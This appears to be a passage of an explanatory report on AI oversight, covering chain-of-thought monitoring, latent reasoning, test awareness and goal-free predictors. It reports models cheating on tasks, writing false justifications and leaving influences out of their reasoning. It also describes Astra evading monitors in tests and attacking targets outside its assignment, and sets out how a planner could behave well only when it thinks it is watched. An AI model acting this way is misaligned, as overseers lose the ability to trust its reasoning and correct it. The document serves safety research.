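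The mouse is a real case of an agent with the wrong goal. The network has channels that track the cheese, but the mouse still often walks to the corner. Showing it the cheese more clearly would therefore probably not be enough. Training it with cheese in many places would address the fault more directly.

*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* reports that giving language-model agents accurate information about the present state improved their decisions without changing their goal, often more so when combined with simulation. But people had built the source of that information by hand for each test, and we don't yet know how an agent could learn such beliefs in a realistic setting.

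When a network fails, it can be hard to tell whether it has an inaccurate picture of its surroundings or lacks commitment to its goal. Arghal and colleagues tried to distinguish the two by comparing each of the language model's moves with two mazes, the real one and the one their probe had decoded from the model's activations. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were correct in the decoded one. The share ranged from 88.4% in mazes with few walls to 37.4% in the densest. The researchers infer that many failures came from an inaccurate picture of the maze rather than a lack of commitment to the goal.

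This is the right kind of comparison, but the percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. A wrong map will make some of the model's mistakes look sensible by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real maze slightly better than the decoded one (about 87% against 82.5%), which would be odd if the decoded maze were exactly what the model believed. Patching changed the model's choices only when the researchers edited all layers at once at particular tokens, so they haven't shown that the model acts on the map their probe found.

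People who maintain AI agents already sort failures along similar lines, using records of what the agent did. *AgentRx* (2026) has one category for agents that misread a tool's output and another for agents that misunderstand the user and pursue the wrong objective. A third covers agents that have the right goal and enough information but skip steps of the plan, a failure that neither a better simulator nor a new target would fix. People can apply these categories because they know what the user asked for. However, they infer the category from behaviour, so they could misclassify an agent with an unusual goal as one that misread information.

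Some faults don't belong clearly to either part. MuZero's value estimate V combines a prediction of what will happen with a judgement of how good that outcome is, so a wrong V could be a fault in both. In DRC, the same weights propose a push and encode its result, so editing them to correct a prediction would also change which routes the agent proposes. An agent that only returns stored responses has no separate prediction or target to repair, so the remaining options are to retrain it or restrict what it can do.

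## Overseeing deliberation that may be hidden

People have to find a wrong prediction or a wrong goal before they can repair it. In a large language model, the easiest place to look is the chain of thought. Developers already have other language models read what their agents write and do, and flag anything suspicious. How well this monitoring can work depends on the agent's monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from a system's actions, outputs and other evidence what it is doing and whether it is working as intended.

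A model that deliberated entirely in its activations would give a monitor little to read. The main reason to think this can't happen on hard problems is how transformers work.

### Why hard problems should leave a written trace

During one run of a transformer, attention can carry information to later positions in the text, but never back down to an earlier layer. The first layer therefore can't use a result from the last layer until the model has written a token. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues infer in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that any long enough chain of dependent steps must pass through the written text.

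If a model has L layers and writes T tokens before its answer, the longest possible chain of computation runs through

L · (T + 1)

layers. Suppose a model has 100 layers and needs five of them to predict one push in Sokoban. Without writing anything, it can't follow a line of play for more than 20 pushes if each push depends on the last. A few tokens would be enough to lengthen the chain. But a token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, so a model that has to pass on a lot of information between steps has to write a lot.

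Korbak and colleagues add a second premise, that people can by default understand what the model writes. This tends to be true because the model learned to write from human text and mostly uses words as people do. It is not guaranteed, because a model could in principle give words private meanings.

They distinguish models that need to write their reasoning down from models that merely tend to. The tendency has helped catch cheating, since models that cheat on a task often write something like "Let's hack" first. Developers who reward only the final answer put no direct pressure on the reasoning to look harmless. But a change in training can remove the tendency, so only a need to write reasoning down could support a strong claim of safety. Even then, the text may omit the incriminating reasoning, and some harmful actions may not require much reasoning.

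A planning problem can also be hard without requiring many sequential steps. A tree with four moves at each of five levels contains 1,364 imagined positions. A program that visits them one at a time needs 1,364 steps, but a network that works out each level in parallel needs only five. The Sokoban networks described earlier extend several routes at once, and one of them does so in a single pass. The argument is therefore strongest for long plans in which every step depends on the one before, and much weaker for comparing many options a few steps ahead, which is also deliberation.

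### How much a model can do without writing

Researchers measure this by making a model answer immediately and estimating its 50% time horizon, the time a person typically takes on tasks that the model gets right half the time. In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould and Woodruff put the horizon at about three minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and found that the horizon of frontier models had doubled roughly every year since 2019. Using data up to April 2026, they gave a median forecast that it could pass 7 minutes by 2028, and they expected it to reach about 30 minutes by the end of the decade.

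GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, seems to have reached that point already. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon*, a follow-up with the same tasks, gives a range of 8 minutes to an hour and a best guess of 15 to 40 minutes. At one doubling a year, going from 3 minutes to 15 would have taken more than two years, and going to 40 nearly four. The range is wide because Astra scored at least 98% on 10 of the 37 benchmarks, which leaves few tasks hard enough to show where it starts to fail.

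According to the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), Astra solved, without writing any working, mathematics problems in AISI's tests that would take strong competition students about 40 minutes. The best earlier model in the tests managed problems that would take them about 6 minutes.

The time a person takes to solve a problem doesn't measure how many sequential steps it needs. A student may spend half an hour recalling a method and doing arithmetic that a network has memorised or can do in parallel. But *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* also reports a large improvement over Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on tasks that do need sequential steps, such as look-ups in which each answer is needed to find the next. Astra still fails on some of these. What it can do in a single pass is still limited, but now includes problems that take a person half an hour.

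A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. According to *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025), if a safety case relies on monitoring the chain of thought, developers also have to show that the model can't cause a catastrophe without using a chain of thought. This gets harder to show as the horizon increases.

### Moving look-ahead into hidden states

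The layer limit is a consequence of the transformer's design, and engineers can change the design. In a looped transformer, the network runs one block of layers several times before it produces a token. If it has L layers and repeats a block of k of them r times, the longest chain in one pass grows to

L + (r − 1) · k

In the 100-layer model, running a 20-layer block five times gives a depth of 180, and the repeats add no words to the text. Kahn (2026) reports in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future ...* that OpenAI used this technique, also called recurrent depth, in part of Astra. The technique is attractive because studies have found that looped models can match ordinary ones with 50% to 90% less computing.

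Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told critics that the company had limited the technique so that Astra's reasoning stays legible. He also expected monitoring to become harder for reasons unrelated to architecture. Several of the safety experts Kahn cites worried less about Astra itself than about the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further. Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, asked Pachocki to lead work on an industry standard.

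Later research supports part of Pachocki's reply. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) finds that models reason better without text when the underlying model is better at predicting text. But it also finds that some architecture changes have the same effect, which partly supports the critics.

Training can also teach look-ahead directly. Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking into the Future*, have a transformer stop at selected points before it writes the next token. It takes the activations from its last layer and feeds them back in as if they were the next piece of text, then repeats this several times:

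zⱼ₊₁ = transformer(text so far, z₁, …, zⱼ)

Each hidden step zⱼ is trained to predict the token j places ahead in the correct answer. The hidden steps can use information from both earlier and later steps, so what the model infers about a later token can change its choice of the next one. In a small Sudoku, for example, the first blank might allow a 1 or a 3. If a later blank in the same row can only be a 3, the first must be a 1.

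The table compares this method with ordinary training and with a model that gets extra dummy tokens but no training to look ahead. The numbers are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Ordinary training | Dummy tokens | Latent look-ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
| Logic questions | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| Mazes | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

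On the full-sized Sudoku, extra computation alone made no difference, while look-ahead nearly tripled the score. In mazes the gain was small. Noci and colleagues interpret the hidden steps as blends of several possible states, which would be one way to keep alternatives open. But the training target is always the one correct continuation, so the results don't show that the model predicts what a rejected option would lead to.

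Ordinary training seems to produce little hidden planning. Hanna and Ameisen found that latent planning grows with model size but rarely reaches more than a few words ahead. A training method that rewards look-ahead in hidden states could lead models to plan further ahead, and monitoring the text would reveal only the finished answer.

### Whether the text shows what drove the answer

Even when a model writes its reasoning down, the text may leave out what influenced the answer. In April 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave two models test questions along with hints about the answer. They selected the cases in which a hint had changed the answer and checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%, according to *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), an article in the Brazilian magazine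 Exame. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often wrote false justifications for those answers.

Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava disputed the measure in 2026. A hint can shape the written steps without being mentioned in them, much as a student who has seen the answer may work towards it by valid algebra. For some models, more than half of the explanations that failed the hint test were faithful by other measures. The low percentages therefore show that models often don't name an influence, but not that the rest of the reasoning is made up.

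A monitor can work from an incomplete account of a model's reasoning if it contains enough evidence to recognise a problem. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) scores the text for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it includes the reasoning needed to reach the answer). These scores take little computation, but even a legible and complete argument may have had no influence on the answer. Researchers would have to check for that influence by editing the text and seeing whether the answer changes.

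OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measures monitorability more directly. A second model reads the chain of thought, the actions or both, and answers a question about what the first model did, such as whether a hint influenced it or whether it cheated on a coding task. The score is in essence

(share of real cases caught) × (share of innocent cases cleared)

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest work scores 0.72, the product of the two rates. A monitor that flags everything scores 0 because it clears no honest work. On this suite, monitors with access to the chain of thought did substantially better than those with access only to actions.

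AISI found a case where a monitor missed more violations when it could read the chain of thought. Exame reports that in a simulated security exercise, a newer version of Astra acting as the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the record of actions, and 51% when it also received the full chain of thought. Nobody has published the number of records or explained the result. AISI points out that models from the same family may share blind spots. The chain of thought may also have given innocent-sounding reasons for actions that looked bad on their own. If so, reading it would help only a monitor that checked those reasons against the actions.

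### The decline during 2026

In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this difficulty as good for safety, because models that can't shape their reasoning text on request probably can't disguise it either. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the company's newest model, Astra, states that Astra is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, better able to control its chain of thought, and less likely to include incriminating information in it.

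Most of the decline comes from Astra writing shorter, less informative reasoning, and sometimes almost none. When Astra and its predecessor wrote equally long chains of thought, the gap mostly closed, though on a few tests Astra still explained an answer as if it had reached it independently when something else had influenced it. Astra's actions alone were easier to interpret than its predecessor's, but monitors that saw everything still did worse on Astra overall.

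OpenAI adds that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to avoid detection, and that Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol. It also found no sign that Astra can hide the reasoning a hard task requires inside text about something else. If this is right, the argument from necessity still holds for tasks beyond what Astra can do in its activations. Control over the text also doesn't prove an intention to deceive. The Russian business outlet Инк reports that in OpenAI's November study, models with more control weren't always better at escaping monitors.

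The November study nevertheless predicts that monitoring models through their chain of thought will become harder as they improve. AISI's researchers reached a similar view through their own tests. In May, *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) drew on 25 expert interviews to describe how oversight might erode. The newest results, published on 2 December in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), indicate that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than the researchers had anticipated.

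### When the agent can simulate its overseer

Longer and more honest reasoning would not solve every problem, because an agent that predicts the consequences of its actions may also predict what its overseer will do about them. Suppose option A is permitted and worth 5 to the agent. Option B is forbidden and worth 10, but an overseer who is watching will block it, and then it is worth nothing. If the agent's simulator gives a probability q that someone is watching, B is worth

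10 · (1 − q)

and the agent chooses B whenever q is below 0.5. In a test that looks like a test, q might be 0.9, so B is worth 1 and the agent chooses A. In ordinary use q might be 0.2, so B is worth 8 and the agent chooses B. Its goal and its planner are the same in both settings. A thousand more tests with q at 0.9 would all show good behaviour and reveal nothing about what happens at 0.2.

An agent can behave differently under observation without simulating anyone. If training penalised an action only in situations that looked like tests, a model-free agent could learn to avoid the action only in those situations. To an overseer, this would look the same as the behaviour of a planner that simulated the overseer's reaction. But the model-free agent's response depends on cues from training, while a planner could also respond to a kind of oversight it had never encountered. If the planner's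 simulator predicts how a reader will react to its chain of thought, the planner can also choose that text for its effect on the reader, as it chooses its other actions.

Conversely, a model can mistake a real environment for a toy one, which OpenAI notes may lead it to act carelessly. In AISI's simulated security exercises, Astra attacked targets outside its assignment, and its reasoning often mentioned that the environment might be simulated. AISI couldn't tell how much this affected Astra's actions. If Astra attacks only targets it correctly takes to be fake, the tests exaggerate the danger. But in earlier incidents, models from other companies wrote that real parts of their surroundings were simulated, and then went ahead.

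OpenAI uses the term "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning in the chain of thought about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. To make its tests harder to recognise, OpenAI took 54,218 real coding tasks from its own staff and had two models, Astra and Sol, redo the last turn of each, with a simulator standing in for the tools. A judge that compared each new version with the original picked the new one as real 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a possible test in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Serious violations were about half as common for Astra as for Sol. They were 57% less common for Astra when OpenAI excluded cases in which either model had voiced suspicion, so voiced suspicion doesn't explain Astra's lower rate.

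Rates are higher in tests designed to provoke misconduct. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples and 27.7% of GPT-5.5's at the same reasoning effort. At Astra's maximum effort, the figure was 50.6%. Given these rates and the short testing period, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

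In November, OpenAI compared six models on one such test and in real coding sessions. According to Exame, the models voiced suspicion of being tested in 57% to 83.7% of test attempts and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, depending on the model. Suppose a model voices suspicion in 70% of tests and 10% of real sessions, and meets both equally often. Its suspicion is then correct seven times out of eight. A planner with a signal that reliable could behave well almost only in tests.

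All of these figures come from what models write. If models write less, the measured rate may fall while the ability stays the same or grows. Even when a model voices suspicion, that doesn't show that the suspicion changed its behaviour. Researchers could test this better by changing only the cues that suggest observation and comparing the model's actions, or by editing the model's internal estimate of q, if they could find one.

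### Predictors without goals

A different approach is to build the simulator separately and give it no goals, so that people don't have to look for a planner inside it. In 2025, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a design of this kind, Scientist AI, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. One part would propose theories that explain the data, and another would use them to answer questions with probabilities. For a plan x, an outcome y and data D, the answer would be

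P(y|x,D) = Σ P(θ|D) · P(y|x,θ)

where the sum runs over theories θ. Suppose a theory with 70% probability implies that a repair has a 1% chance of flooding a basement, while a rival theory with 30% probability implies a 40% chance. The answer is 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.4, or about 13%. A system that used only its favourite theory would answer 1%.

People could query the predictor and make the decisions themselves, or a limited planner could propose actions and a fixed rule could reject any whose predicted chance of harm was too high. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the predictor this way to check other AI agents. Overseers could log every query and test the planner by editing the predictions it receives. A predictor with no goals about outcomes would also have no incentive to change its answers during a test.

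The most common objection is that such systems will lose to agents. Gwern Branwen's 2016 essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* argues that customers want systems that get things done, and that a system that chooses its own data and computations will learn better than one that waits for questions. Averaging over many theories also takes a lot of computation. The reply is that a company could keep its agents and add the predictor as a check. OpenAI already does something comparable by monitoring all of Astra's tool use for outside customers, at what it calls significant compute cost. But its other choices show how much efficiency matters. Инк reports that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger one with a short chain and is easier to monitor, but costs more to run.

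A predictor also becomes part of an agent once someone puts it in a loop with a planner. The web agent SiRA, described earlier, does this by prompting a language model. The planner then also needs oversight, and its search makes the predictor's mistakes matter more. If a planner considers 1,000 harmful plans and the predictor wrongly passes one in a hundred, ten get through, and the planner may rank those ten highest because they achieve the most. Limiting the number of proposals reduces this risk but also makes the planner less capable.

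The hardest objection is that a planner with its own aims could arise inside the predictor. Byrnes's reasons for thinking this unlikely, described earlier, would apply better to a purpose-built predictor than to one made from a language model.

Predictions that influence events cause a subtler problem. If everyone trusts a predictor, its forecast that a bank will fail comes true because depositors withdraw their money, and its forecast that the bank is safe comes true because they stay calm. Training that rewards accuracy on such questions could favour whichever answer makes the world easier to predict. The predictor would then be steering events even though nobody gave it a goal. Stuart Armstrong has suggested hiding the answer from everyone on a few randomly chosen occasions and scoring the predictor only on those answers. The predictor then has to forecast what happens when nobody reads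 its answer, which makes the answer less useful to people who do read it.

Bengio and colleagues also rely on the training objective. For given data and starting assumptions there is one correct set of probabilities, so a predictor that reached it could not shade its answers towards an aim, and more computing should bring a predictor closer to it. This is a good argument about a predictor that has reached the correct probabilities, but a real network stops short of them, and its remaining errors could still favour an aim. Researchers would therefore still have to search the predictor's activations for a planner.
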